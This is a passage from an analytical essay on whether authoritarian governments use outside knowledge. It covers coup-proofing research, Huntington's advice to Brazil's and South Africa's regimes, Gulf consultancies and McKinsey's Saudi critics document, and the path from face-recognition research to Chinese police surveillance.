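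This is the best evidence among these cases that planners kept and used a scholar's work. They probably valued it as a justification, since it didn't tell them how to win over a general. But in a coordination game, a justification can affect the result. An officer who thinks others will accept an order as lawful will expect them to obey it, and is then more likely to obey it himself. So the distinction between a blueprint and a pretext is less sharp for legal texts than for a book that a prosecutor cites after a crackdown.

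The commentary made little difference, because the two commanders refused. The idea was also much older than Martins's work. Brazil's first constitution, in 1824, gave the emperor a "moderating power" over the other branches, and officers later claimed something similar for the army. Without Martins, Bolsonaro's circle would have had the same argument but a less respectable authority to cite.

### Which came first, coup-proofing or the research on it

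Rulers may also read this literature. James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, published the best-known article on coup-proofing in 1999. He described how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected their rulers by giving sensitive posts to relatives and members of loyal communities, building armed forces parallel to the regular army, and setting up security agencies that watched one another. All three governments had used these methods for decades, so they did not need to learn them from him. Iraq's Republican Guard, for instance, dates from the 1960s.

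Jammeh's measures match Quinlivan's description closely enough that the Atlantic article calls them coup-proofing. He filled the State Guards with members of his own ethnic group, the Jola, and built a network of informers. But he set up his National Intelligence Agency in 1995, four years before Quinlivan's article, and his own experience gave him reason to take precautions. Soldiers had tried to overthrow him in 1994 and 1995, and he had come to power because his predecessor's guards didn't resist. His precautions also produced the leader of the 2014 plot, Sanneh, who lost his command after he refused to fire subordinates without cause and his superior discovered that he was a Mandinka, not a Jola. Jammeh lost an election in December 2016 and left the country the next month under pressure from West African troops.

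Saddam Hussein's changes in how tightly he controlled his army are also easier to explain by experience than by reading. Political scientists have shown that armies organized to prevent coups tend to fight badly, but Saddam found this out during the war with Iran, before this research was published. He gave his generals more freedom after serious defeats in 1986, then tightened control again once the war was over.

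No known document shows a ruler or his security chief consulting work by Quinlivan or the scholars who followed him. This is only weak evidence that they don't use this research, because few such documents become public and an adviser could pass on a finding without naming its author.

A better test would use a finding that contradicts what rulers usually do. Erica De Bruin, an American political scientist, found in 2018 that creating a new rival force makes a coup attempt more likely in the following year, presumably because regular officers resent it. A ruler who believed this would hesitate to create one. If new presidential guards became rarer after 2018, especially where rulers have advisers who follow such research, that would suggest that rulers or their advisers were reading it. The records that American forces seized in Iraq in 2003 allow a more direct check. They include tapes of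 Saddam's meetings and files from his security services, and they cover the first years after Quinlivan's article, which used Iraq as one of its main cases.

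## Analysis that consultancies, scholars and publicity firms supplied to autocrats

A government that commissions a study chooses the question, pays for the work and receives the answer in private. It is certain to have the study and almost certain to read it, whereas most published work probably never reaches autocrats or goes unread. Researchers can therefore go straight to whether the government used the advice and whether it made a difference, by comparing what the adviser recommended with what the government did.

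That comparison requires the adviser's paper, which clients rarely release. When a US Senate subcommittee asked four firms, including the consultancy McKinsey, about their work for Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the fund went to a Saudi court to stop them from handing over documents. Outsiders learn about most cases from leaks, lawsuits and archives, so the known cases lean towards scandals and failures.

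### Huntington in Brazil and South Africa

Brazil's generals had ruled since a coup in 1964. In October 1972, during the regime's most repressive phase, the president's chief of staff, Leitão de Abreu, asked the Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington how an authoritarian system could relax its controls and which country Brazil should copy. Huntington answered in a 16-page paper on "decompression", which officials read in 1973. In February 1974 he discussed it with General Golbery do Couto e Silva, the main strategist for incoming president Ernesto Geisel.

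Huntington saw decompression as a way to stabilize military rule. *Samuel P. Huntington, Brazilian 'Decompression' and Democracy* (Pereira 2021) compares Huntington's paper with what Geisel and his successor did.

| Huntington's advice | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Move gradually and keep control | It moved gradually, as it almost certainly would have anyway |
| Settle the presidential succession first | It had regulated the succession two months before he wrote the paper |
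| Build a dominant party like the one that then ran Mexico | It allowed several parties in 1979, partly to split the opposition |
| Restore civil and political rights last | It eased censorship and restored habeas corpus before it changed the party system |
| Avoid tying the process to one leader | Geisel directed it personally |

Geisel later said that nothing had come of the talks, and Golbery called the paper "pedestrian". Pereira concedes that both men may have played down Huntington's part to enlarge their own. But in a 2002 letter to Cândido Mendes, the Brazilian academic who had arranged his visits, Huntington wrote warmly of their joint efforts with Golbery to help Brazil towards democracy. Lemos (2014), in *The Harvard Connection and the Politics of Decompression*, also credits him with helping to develop the regime's strategy, though the table makes that hard to accept for his specific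 advice.

The paper may still have had some influence. According to the State Department's *Telegram 1850 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State*, "decompression" quickly became the fashionable term in political circles after Huntington's 1974 visit. His proposal for a dominant party also provoked the Brazilian political scientist Wanderley Guilherme dos Santos to write a paper that put civil and political rights first. The regime eventually followed that order. Nobody has shown that Santos's paper was the reason, but officials can learn from a proposal by working out why they dislike it.

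Huntington gave his best-known advice in South Africa in a public lecture to the country's political science association in Johannesburg on September 17, 1981. An academic journal printed it that December. The prime minister, P. W. Botha, was then revising the apartheid system. Huntington thought minority rule would become increasingly hard to maintain, and advised reformers on how to change it. The Harvard Crimson (1987) quotes him as saying that reform and repression could go together "within limits" and that the process might require duplicity and deceit.

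The Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, published the charge that Huntington was an unofficial adviser to Botha's government and that his ideas marked the start of "a decade of blood". Gerrit Olivier, an emeritus professor, said it was slander to call Huntington a villain of apartheid, because he was asking how the country could move from a repressive system to a more inclusive one. The lecture supports both readings, since Huntington recommended repression as a means to reform.

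In 1982 a committee of the President's Council, which advised the government on a new constitution, quoted Huntington at length in a report, according to the footnotes The Harvard Crimson printed with its article. This is fairly good evidence that officials read him. But the ruling party had proposed separate parliaments for white, Coloured and Indian South Africans in 1977, and the 1983 constitution kept that basic design. *The Storms of Reforms* (Stemmet, 2013) describes the reform strategy as an attempt to change the system while safeguarding minority power, an aim Botha's party didn't get from Huntington. Huntington's lecture probably gave the committee a respectable argument for what it already meant to propose.

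### What foreign experts told Gulf monarchs

In *Adviser to the King*, Calvert Jones (2019) asked whether expert advisers make authoritarian rule more rational or more legitimate. The consulting market in the Gulf monarchies exceeded $2.7 billion in 2015. Jones spent 19 months in the region between 2009 and 2017, interviewed more than 65 advisers and watched some of them with rulers at palace events. Most of the evidence concerns education reform, with some on city planning, infrastructure and economic policy.

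Advisers were useful at first, collecting data that rulers had never seen and reporting embarrassing problems. Then many learned to say less, because rulers blamed them for failures and could dismiss or deport them without explanation, and rivals were waiting to replace them. One adviser in the United Arab Emirates planned a seven-year school reform. The education minister cut it to five years and the ruler of Dubai to three, and the adviser went along despite his doubts. When another expert warned officials that no country had reformed its schools without investing a lot of time, they welcomed the chance to be the first.

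Rulers became overconfident because they had famous experts advising them and nobody insisted on the limits of that advice. When a reform failed, they tended to blame those advisers and hire others, and they kept few records that the next team could learn from. A planner in Kuwait said that each new team received terms of reference copied from the previous team's.

Advisers may exaggerate how frank they were at first, because they have reason to describe themselves as honest people worn down by the system. Their admissions are easier to believe, such as that of a former consultant in Abu Dhabi who said he had once made up some performance indicators.

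Rulers also hoped that experts would impress their citizens. Jones tested whether they do in three experiments, in which Kuwaiti university students read an invented news story about a reform and then rated the reform. Their support was scored from 0 to 1.

| Students | Versions of the story | Average support for the reform |
|---|---|---|
| 281 women | No experts / international experts | 0.67 / 0.63 |
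| 200 women | American / Kuwaiti / Chinese experts | 0.63 / 0.71 / 0.71 |
| 167 men | Experts who arrived yesterday / ten years in Kuwait | 0.49 / 0.71 |

Students who read about international experts supported the reform slightly less. They also reported a little less patriotism, though more optimism about technology. All the subjects were students, and older citizens may react differently. Jones thinks rulers may gain some standing with foreign governments and investors, whose opinion the experiments didn't test.

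On this evidence, experts neither consistently improved decisions nor won over the public. The same may not be true of advice on staying in power, because a ruler can ignore a failing school reform for years but soon finds out if a plan for policing protests has failed.

### McKinsey's list of Saudi critics

On October 20, 2018, less than three weeks after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, the New York Times reported on a nine-page McKinsey document about Saudi reactions to austerity. McKinsey's analysts had found that the policies received twice as much coverage on Twitter as in the country's traditional media, and that most of the reaction was negative. They named three accounts that drove the discussion. Kennedy's *Tom Friedman, MBS and a McKinsey metaphor gone horribly wrong* quotes the Times passage identifying the account holders as the writer Khalid al-Alkami, the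 dissident Omar Abdulaziz, who was living in Canada, and an anonymous user called Ahmad.

Al-Alkami was later arrested, according to a Saudi human rights group. Abdulaziz said that officials had imprisoned two of his brothers and hacked his phone, and a researcher at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital surveillance, supported his claims. The anonymous account was shut down.

McKinsey replied that no Saudi authority had commissioned the document, which drew on public information and was intended mainly for an internal audience. The firm said it was "horrified" by the possibility of misuse, had seen no evidence of it, and was investigating who had received the document. *McKinsey boss Kevin Sneader backs firm as a force for good* reports that Sneader, who then led McKinsey, later said he struggled to see how the document could have led to a crackdown. If the firm is right,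 the document was an internal paper that got out, not commissioned advice. O'Dwyer's (2018), a public relations trade publication, gives the document's title as "Sample scan of Arabic social media analysis", which would suit either an internal exercise or a demonstration for a possible client.

The causal claim became stronger as others repeated the story. The Times passage says the arrest and the other measures came after the document. In her letter to McKinsey three days later, US senator Elizabeth Warren (2018) wrote that officials had reportedly acted after reviewing it, and O'Dwyer's stated outright that Saudi Arabia had used it against the three. Nobody has published evidence that a Saudi official read it. Abdulaziz (2021) sued McKinsey in New York, and according to Middle East Eye's *Saudi dissident files lawsuit against McKinsey for outing him as MBS opponent*, he alleged that the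 firm had reported on him to the crown prince, exposing him to threats and attempts on his life.

Even if officials read the document, they already knew about Abdulaziz. Canada had given him asylum in 2013, and in 2015 a Twitter employee working for Saudi officials had looked up private data on thousands of users, reportedly including him. Saudi authorities arrested al-Alkami in September 2017, in a sweep that also caught prominent clerics and other writers. The document could have added a ranking of the most influential critics, from a firm the government respected. That is closer to Bostrom's attention hazard than to new information, but it could matter a good deal to the people at the top of the list.

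### What reputation firms sell

Some of the analysis that autocrats pay for is meant for foreign readers. Monitor Group, a consulting firm that Harvard professors helped to found, worked for Muammar Gaddafi's government from 2006 to 2008. Libyan exiles obtained its memos and posted them online in 2009. The work included an economic strategy, and HuffPost (2011) also describes a plan to bring selected experts to Libya to meet senior officials, give lectures and then write articles that put the country in a better light. In a 2007 memo to Gaddafi's intelligence chief, Monitor proposed to present Gaddafi as "a thinker and intellectual", according to Odisha TV's *Gaddafi paid millions to US firms to polish his image*. Monitor also planned a book about his philosophy and, as Mother Jones (2011) reported, helped his son Saif with a doctoral dissertation.

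Monitor at first said the visits were a small part of a wider effort to build civil society. In May 2011, after an inquiry by outside lawyers, the firm admitted it should have registered some of the work under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). It called the book project a "serious mistake" and regretted its help with the dissertation, The Guardian reported. Its managing partner still stood by most of the work. Benjamin Barber, a political theorist who had visited Libya, told NPR that he had been working for change from within while the Bush administration was building new alliances, according to KUNC (2011). Dirk Vandewalle, a historian of modern Libya, answered that few people who had watched Gaddafi over the years had any illusions about him.

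McCauley reported that Monitor, in its late filing, put its fees at $3 million, with expenses capped at $2.5 million, and described the aim as taking advantage of relations that had already improved. Gaddafi's decision in 2003 to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programs probably did more for his reputation than visits by professors, but by March 2011 Western aircraft were bombing his forces.

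*Making the World Safe for Dictatorship* (2021), by Alexander Dukalskis, studies this trade and separates promotional tactics from obstructive ones. Promotional tactics, such as Monitor's work for Libya, spread a favorable picture of a regime abroad. Obstructive tactics, such as threatening exiles or hacking a dissident's phone in Canada, silence unfavorable accounts. FARA filings are the best public source on promotional work in the United States, because firms have to disclose clients, fees and activities. They are much less useful for studying what rulers learn. As Mother Jones pointed out, a firm may advise a foreign government on economic or political reform without registering, so much of that advice doesn't appear in the filings.

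In 2007 the American journalist Ken Silverstein posed as a representative of investors in Turkmenistan, one of the world's most closed dictatorships. Lobbying firms in Washington offered to arrange trips for members of Congress and to place friendly opinion articles by experts.

Myanmar's military rulers, who had seized power in 2021, bought similar help in 2025. On July 31, the day they formally handed power to an interim government led by their own commander, the information ministry agreed to pay DCI Group $3 million a year to help rebuild relations with the United States. DCI, a Washington firm, had worked for an earlier junta in 2002.

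That November the US government announced that it would end temporary protection for Myanmar citizens in the United States, citing the military's planned elections as a sign of progress. The military's allied party won those elections, which ended in January 2026. The Trump administration was ending such protection for people from many countries and needed little persuading, so the announcement is weak evidence that the contract worked. The US Treasury had also lifted sanctions on several of the junta's allies a week before the ministry signed the contract.

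### What open publication adds for a regime that can buy advice

Poorer governments could gain more from published analysis than rich ones, even though they read less of it. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a rich monarchy's interior ministry has an even chance of reading a new study of protest policing, but would learn its main point from consultants or allies 98 times in 100 anyway. Publication then changes what the ministry knows in one case in 100. A poorer ministry with fewer staff might read the study only one time in ten but have no other source half the time, so publication changes what it knows in five cases in 100. If the poorer ministry had almost nobody to read foreign research, the rich ministry would gain more.

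Published analysis may also give rich regimes frank criticism, which they find hard to buy. A scholar at a foreign university doesn't need the regime to renew his visa or extend his contract, so he can write that a policy will fail, which the advisers Jones studied often stopped saying. But a ruler who punishes frank advisers probably won't reward an official who brings him a frank article, so this advantage is most likely to matter in governments where subordinates can still argue.

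Paid advice and published work also support each other. Huntington's 1968 book had already analyzed Brazil's coup and the problems of the officers who led it, which made him a natural choice of adviser. Monitor wanted visitors whose writing had made them influential. Brookings traced a 2016 Saudi cabinet reshuffle to a McKinsey report, probably *Saudi Arabia Beyond Oil*, which had been publicly available online since December 2015. The firm's contacts presumably got it read. When a published finding reaches a ruler through a consultant, outside observers will credit the consultant, so the cases above may understate what publication contributed.

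A regime short of money may still be able to hire outside firms. Myanmar's junta, for example, paid a lobbying firm $3 million a year during a civil war. Regimes that Western firms avoid can turn to allies, as Venezuela did with its Cuban advisers. Published analysis is hardest to replace for people who don't yet control a government or have only just won one, such as a party leader who plans to stay in office after losing the next election or a colonel with a few loyal battalions. Asking a consultant or a foreign embassy for advice would reveal their plans, though AI models may now give them tailored advice in private.

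## Research on face and ethnicity recognition and its use in state surveillance

A police department that buys a face-recognition system can benefit from published research without anyone in the department reading it, because the company's engineers have. A minister who hires a consultant, by contrast, still has to understand the advice and decide to follow it. Face recognition matches a face in an image to a known person. Ethnicity recognition estimates a person's ethnic group from their face, and Chinese police have used it to pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from the region of Xinjiang. Both belong to computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images. Researchers in this field publish many of their methods and share much of their data.

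### From a dataset to a police camera

Research can reach the police in five stages. Someone releases a dataset, researchers use it to develop and publish a method, a company builds a product, a police department signs a contract, and officers use the system.

| Stage | Main records | What the records usually leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | Papers that cite it, copies on code-sharing sites | Use by companies that don't publish |
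| Published method | Papers, citations, patents | Whether anyone built the patented idea |
| Company product | Software registrations, sales material | Which data and methods the engineers used |
| State contract | Procurement notices | Secret purchases, and whether the system worked |
| Deployment | Leaked police files, reporters' visits | What officers did with the results |

Published research can seldom be linked to government procurement records. On August 29, 2018, for example, a municipal police department in Heilongjiang, in China's northeast, signed a contract for a face-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found the contract among nearly three million government contracts. It lists the buyer, the seller, the date and the scale, but not which papers the company's engineers had read.

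### Papers and patents

In a 2025 study in Nature, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues tried to connect research with later technology through patents, which often cite the papers they build on. According to the press release in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, they collected more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer-vision conference from 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. The number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. The United States and China produced by far the most of these papers.

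They also read a random sample of 100 papers and patents by hand. 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, an interview about an earlier version of the study, explains that they did this partly because the field's jargon hides its subject. For example, "object detection" often means detecting people. In the sample, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data relating to humans.

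That category is much broader than police surveillance. It includes detecting faces and limbs, people shopping, and spaces such as homes and offices, so a patent for counting supermarket customers could fall into it. The conference also grew a great deal between the 1990s and the 2010s, so some of the fivefold rise would have happened even if the share of surveillance work had stayed the same. A citation in a patent is good evidence that an inventor, lawyer or examiner knew of a paper, but weaker evidence that the invention needed it. The study makes a strong case that the field mostly studies people and that patent holders draw on its work, but it can't establish how much of that work reached the police.

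### Recognizing Uyghurs, Tibetans and Koreans

In *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) looked for the parts of the face that best distinguish three ethnic groups in China. The paper appeared in a journal owned by Wiley, an American company, and one of the researchers, Wanquan Liu, worked at Curtin University in Australia. *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*, by the surveillance industry publication IPVM, reports that they photographed 300 students aged 18 to 22 at Dalian Minzu University, 100 each of Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean ethnicity, in ideal light and pose. Using the best region of the face, which includes the eyes, nose and mouth, they identified a student's group with 78 per cent accuracy.

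IPVM found that the study stated no purpose beyond a possible use in anthropology. But Needham reported for Reuters that the Chinese government had funded the study and that it mentioned border control, customs checks and public security as promising uses of face recognition.

The method would have been nearly useless on a street camera. Suppose one passer-by in 1,000 is Uyghur and the method's errors are spread evenly, so it labels 11 per cent of everyone else as Uyghur. Among 100,000 people, it would correctly flag 78 of the 100 Uyghurs and wrongly flag about 11,000 others, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be right. In addition, most passers-by would be Han Chinese, and the researchers hadn't photographed any Han Chinese people.

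Companies were selling such alerts anyway. IPVM lists "Uyghur alarms" from Huawei and Megvii, and similar products from the camera makers Dahua and Hikvision. It found none for Tibetans or Koreans, although the paper covered all three groups. IPVM may have missed some, but if none existed, police demand determined what companies built, since the published research was equally available for each group.

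### The campaign for retractions

The paper became widely known in May 2019, when Os Keyes, a graduate student, posted it on Twitter. That year, Yves Moreau, a professor of engineering at KU Leuven in Belgium, began pressing Wiley to retract it. Wiley answered that the article was about a specific technology, not its application, a defense that Prindle Institute's *AI and Pure Science* traces to the distinction between pure and applied science. Wiley also argued that face recognition would benefit from research on people who weren't white. IPVM objected that the paper wasn't about recognizing individuals. The researchers had written that the facial regions that worked best in their study were unsuitable for general face recognition.

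A Curtin University investigation concluded in 2021 that Liu had obtained neither the students' informed consent nor the required ethical approval. The approval letter from Dalian was dated two months after the researchers submitted the paper. Curtin asked Wiley to retract the paper. By then, Liu had resigned and taken a post at Sun Yat-sen University, one of China's leading universities.

In September 2020, Wiley published an expression of concern, which warns readers without withdrawing an article. In March 2024 it issued *Correction to "Expression of Concern"* (2024), but still did not retract the article. The correction concerns the date of the photographs, which the researchers had told the journal they took in 2014. Images from the same collection seem to appear in a conference paper from 2010 and a Chinese master's thesis from 2012. The engineering association IEEE did retract a related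 study, because its face database no longer existed and its researchers hadn't answered a question about consent.

Moreau has had more success challenging genetics papers. He told Retraction Watch (*Study of China's ethnic minorities retracted*, 2020) that more than 100 papers on the forensic genetics of Tibetan and Muslim minorities had at least one co-author from the Chinese police. The Intercept (2021) reported that the journal Human Genetics had retracted one of the papers he challenged, and that its publisher, Springer Nature, had withdrawn two others that year for similar reasons. In February 2024 another journal retracted 18 papers he had flagged, according to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP.

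Editors cited missing or doubtful consent as the reason, not how police might use the results. Times Higher Education's *Publishers urged to take stronger stance on Uighur persecution* reports that Springer Nature was asking editors to take extra care where researchers might not have obtained free consent, and that Elsevier was writing fuller guidelines for face-recognition research. A laboratory with proper consent forms could publish much the same method under such rules.

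Retractions also came too late to keep the results from the police, since officers who co-write a paper know its results before it is published. Coda Story describes another such paper, on finding "terrorism" and "extreme religion" in Uyghur script, which local police co-wrote for a 2018 biometrics conference in Xinjiang. Retractions could still reduce the rewards for this work, since foreign publication helps a Chinese academic's career, and they may discourage foreign co-authors. But Liu's move suggests that losing standing abroad needn't harm a researcher much at home.

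Part of Moreau's case would hold even if retractions didn't hinder the police. He told IPVM that researchers who call technology neutral are engaging in "moral disengagement", which would be a fault even if the police never used their work. Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say* reports that Nature surveyed 480 people who work on face recognition, computer vision and AI, and that some were deeply worried about the ethics of the field while others saw no problem with academic studies.

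### Datasets that outlived their withdrawal

In 2016 Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of more than 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people, taken from the web without their permission. Microsoft took it down in 2019, within days of a Financial Times report that companies were using it, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*. Fortune (2019) lists IBM, Panasonic, Alibaba, Nvidia, Hitachi, SenseTime and Megvii among the users. SenseTime and Megvii supplied equipment to officials in Xinjiang.

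The list comes from citations in AI papers, so it connects the dataset to companies' published research, not to anything they sold. From the citations alone, a reader can't tell whether SenseTime trained a police product on the images or its researchers used them only to compare methods for a conference paper.

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan studied what happened after MS-Celeb-1M was withdrawn. They examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited it or two other face and person datasets. One of the other two was DukeMTMC, a set of videos of people on Duke University's campus, which its creators had also withdrawn.

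| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | Still on two public archives | No copies found |
| Derived datasets with original images | Five still available | Two still available |
| Models trained on the data | 20 repositories still available | None found |
| Uses in 2020 papers, from a sample of about a fifth | 54 | 73 |

If the sample is representative, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives about 270 times in papers from 2020, the year after Microsoft removed it. The true number is probably higher, because Peng and colleagues may have missed some derivatives. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, they counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its withdrawal.

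Microsoft licensed the images only for non-commercial research. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories offering models trained on them. Only three kept that restriction, and the other 18 had licenses that allow commercial use. A company could therefore download a working model without handling the images or seeing Microsoft's terms.

The withdrawals were also a poor test of whether researchers will respect a clear request to stop, because neither team plainly told users that the data should no longer be used. Microsoft told the press it had removed the site because "the research challenge is over". One of the creators of DukeMTMC apologized for breaking his university's research rules, but not on the dataset's official page. A clear statement might have persuaded conferences to reject papers that used the data, though users would still have had their copies.

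### What Chinese police bought after unrest

The best evidence on contracts comes from economics. Beraja and colleagues asked whether Chinese police buy face recognition in response to unrest, and whether unrest then falls. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. To measure purchases, they matched government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 7,837 Chinese companies that make face-recognition products, and identified 28,023 contracts with police and other public security bodies.

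They tracked China's prefectures, the administrative level below the province, by quarter, adjusting for lasting differences between prefectures and for nationwide changes. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police AI contracts rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the following quarter. Based on the study's averages, that is about 18 more events and 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per prefecture each quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, so the police seem to have been responding to it rather than preparing for it.

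A local slump could still have caused both the protests and the purchases, so the economists used the weather, much as Houle and colleagues had used rainfall. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm may affect whether people also protest in a particular city, but it should not otherwise affect police purchases of software. Counting only the unrest that weather predicted gave estimates between 0.35 and 0.38. These depend somewhat on how the program randomly divides the data. Across 100 divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, much closer to the original figure.

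It is harder to tell whether the technology reduced protest, because police buy most of it where they expect unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that usually encourages unrest had a smaller effect where police had already bought more AI. In prefectures with an average amount of police AI, a one standard deviation increase in such weather went with a 0.92 standard deviation increase in unrest. Where police had one standard deviation more AI, the increase was about 0.69, a quarter less. The difference was larger where police had both AI and many high-resolution cameras, but the researchers detected no effect from cameras alone. They also detected none from AI bought by public banks, hospitals and schools, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects better-run cities.

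The estimate of a quarter is rough, as the published margins of error allow for anything from almost no effect to a reduction of nearly half. Police departments that bought a lot of AI may also have recruited more informers, which the study's checks on police hiring and officials' careers wouldn't reveal. If those departments also kept protests out of the news, the data would miss them. This is less of a worry because the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. The main analysis also excludes contracts that provincial governments signed, including almost 40 per cent of police AI contracts in Xinjiang, so it describes ordinary Chinese cities better than Xinjiang, where surveillance is heaviest.

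The study shows fairly clearly how research reached the police. Local unrest created the demand, and companies already had a product to sell. A police chief who ordered a system after a riot had learned from an event, much as the Belarusian authorities did after 2006. The published research affected only what he could buy.

Two years after a company's first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, a rise of 48.6 per cent. Such companies were also about three times as likely to start exporting. Foreign governments can therefore buy the software too, even if they have nobody who can understand the research.

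### What Western publication contributed

Publication abroad probably did very little to improve the recognition of Uyghur faces. Chinese researchers photographed the students at a Chinese university and were apparently using some of the images by 2010, eight years before the Wiley article. Police could also have used identity documents and checkpoints to collect far more images of Uyghur faces than a laboratory could.

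MS-Celeb-1M may have mattered more. Ten million labeled faces would have saved a young company a lot of work, and a trained model would have saved it more. But police contracts give companies access to government data, and the Heilongjiang system alone had to cover about 300 times as many people as Microsoft's collection. Companies without such contracts were therefore the most likely to depend on public data. Only 1,095 of the 7,837 companies won any work from public security bodies. If smaller companies had lacked the dataset, the police could presumably have bought from SenseTime or Megvii instead, perhaps at a higher price.

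Of the published research, general methods and shared tests are the most likely to have contributed substantially to state surveillance. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a dataset the University of Massachusetts released in 2007, gave researchers everywhere a common test of face recognition. In 2014 a group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong reported that its system had outperformed people on this test, and the group's leader, Tang Xiaoou, founded SenseTime that year. Beraja and colleagues note that Chinese companies later took the top four places in an accuracy ranking by a US government agency. A high ranking lets a company show buyers that its product works, even if they can't judge the method.

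However, the methods often moved with people. Researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing developed residual networks, a design that made much deeper image-recognition systems practical, and published it in 2015. One of them, Jian Sun, became chief scientist at Megvii the next year. Megvii would have got his expertise whether or not Microsoft had published the paper. An article on the website of the Central Tibetan Administration, the Tibetan government in exile, reports that at least two Chinese scientists who worked with the public security ministry on predicting faces from DNA had received funding from respected European institutions. Funding scientists contributes more directly to their work than publishing their results, and it is easier to refuse.

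Open research as a whole surely made face recognition arrive sooner, in China as elsewhere, but we can only guess how much sooner because no major country developed the technology without such research. Any single Western paper or dataset most likely saved a modest amount of time and money for companies that had several other ways to get what they needed. Researchers would need companies' training records to make a better estimate. If a product that police used had been trained on MS-Celeb-1M, engineers could retrain it without those images and measure how much worse it performed.

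### Methods and arguments

An engineer can download a trained model, run it on a test set and know within hours how accurate it is, without reading the paper that describes it. He doesn't have to agree with the paper or understand why the model's creators wanted to limit its use, and the missing licenses suggest that such limits are easily lost. A study of why regimes fall is harder to use, because someone has to find it convincing, decide what it means for his own country and persuade colleagues to act, usually without being able to test the advice first.

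A method also needs only one interested reader among thousands. If each of the 7,837 companies has an independent one in 1,000 chance of turning a certain method into a product, the probability that at least one does so is more than 99.9 per cent, and every police department can then buy the product. A strategic argument with the same chance of persuading one particular security council would still have only a one in 1,000 chance. This comparison somewhat understates the argument's chances, because a strategist at a ministry's research institute can also pass it upwards, and Chinese institutions monitor and translate foreign writing on AI. But a ruler must understand the argument to benefit from it, whereas a company can turn a method into a product that works for buyers who don't understand the method.

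Yanukovych copied Russian methods in a country with different networks of power, and those methods helped to bring him down. Face recognition is easier to move between countries. It can be less accurate on people unlike those in its training data, but engineers can measure the loss and correct it with local images. It also needs cameras, data and staff to act on the results, which a government has or can get but a colonel planning a coup usually can't. After buying AI, Chinese police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks.

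Engineers who use a published method can leave citations, patents, licenses and model files, while a minister who takes an idea from an article may leave no record. Face recognition research therefore has a longer paper trail partly because of how engineers work.

A policy report on protest surveillance might come with working code or a labeled dataset, which a security service could use while ignoring all the report's recommendations. Most other readers would lose little if the report left out the code.

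## Chinese state monitoring and translation of foreign AI writing

An essay on AI strategy can help a government only if someone there reads it or hears a summary. China has organized people to read foreign publications since the 1950s. *China's Use of Open Sources* (2022), a blog's copy of a chapter from a 2013 book by William Hannas, James Mulvenon and Anna Puglisi, dates the national system to August 1956. That month the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a science plan telling information workers to report foreign advances quickly, so that Chinese scientists could save time and avoid repeating work. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC), founded in 1958, became the system's center. By 1966 the system offered 11,000 foreign periodicals and more than five million foreign patents.

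### What the collectors look for

The system's early customers built nuclear weapons, satellites and computers. ISTIC has a military counterpart, the China Defense Science and Technology Information Center, where Huo Zhongwen and Wang Zongxiao taught a graduate course that they turned into a 361-page textbook in 1991. They criticized older collectors for gathering whatever they could, waiting for someone to ask for it and judging themselves by volume. They wanted collectors to start from what a customer needed and calculate the probability of finding it by the customer's deadline. A US congressional publication took about a year to arrive through a state importer, but two or three months through an office abroad and two or three weeks through a document company.

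This way of working suits engineers, who can name the alloy or patent they want, better than senior officials, who can't easily request an argument about AI and power that they have never heard of. But Huo and Wang also recommended reading congressional papers on defense to learn how the American military saw the world and why it wanted particular weapons. Analysts with that training would probably read an American essay on AI strategy for what it reveals about American plans, much as an analyst in Moscow might have read RAND's study of Russia.

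A state's possession of a document is weak evidence that its officials read it. In January 1989 China's science commission complained that some regions had duplicate documents nobody used while others had too few, and that indexes were incomplete. Huo and Wang wrote that many important people regarded information work as merely "supplemental". In *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology*, Hannas and Chang (2019) found that civilian and military collection of open literature was highly systematized, but that much of the wider effort to acquire technology was disorganized and duplicative. They also found that outsiders usually can't trace a targeted collection effort back to the office that ordered it, which makes it very hard to document whether the material was used.

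Other collectors work alongside the institutes. *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes science diplomats in 52 countries who look for technological breakthroughs and investments. Their sections filed 642 reports between 2015 and 2020. In *Private Eyes* (2023), Recorded Future, a security company that sells intelligence, names foreign think tanks and universities among the Chinese military's likely sources. It reports that the military also buys analysis from private firms, state enterprises and universities. A government center in Shenzhen claims that its AI models analyze all the major databases of scientific literature, according to CSET's translation of its website, *International Science and Technology Information Center*.

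Most of this monitoring and translation concerns technology. Officials who want political analysis can turn to think tanks such as the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which foreign scholars regard as an arm of the Ministry of State Security. After a reorganization in 2000, the government also asked the organizations that collect technical information to advise leaders and take a direct part in making policy.

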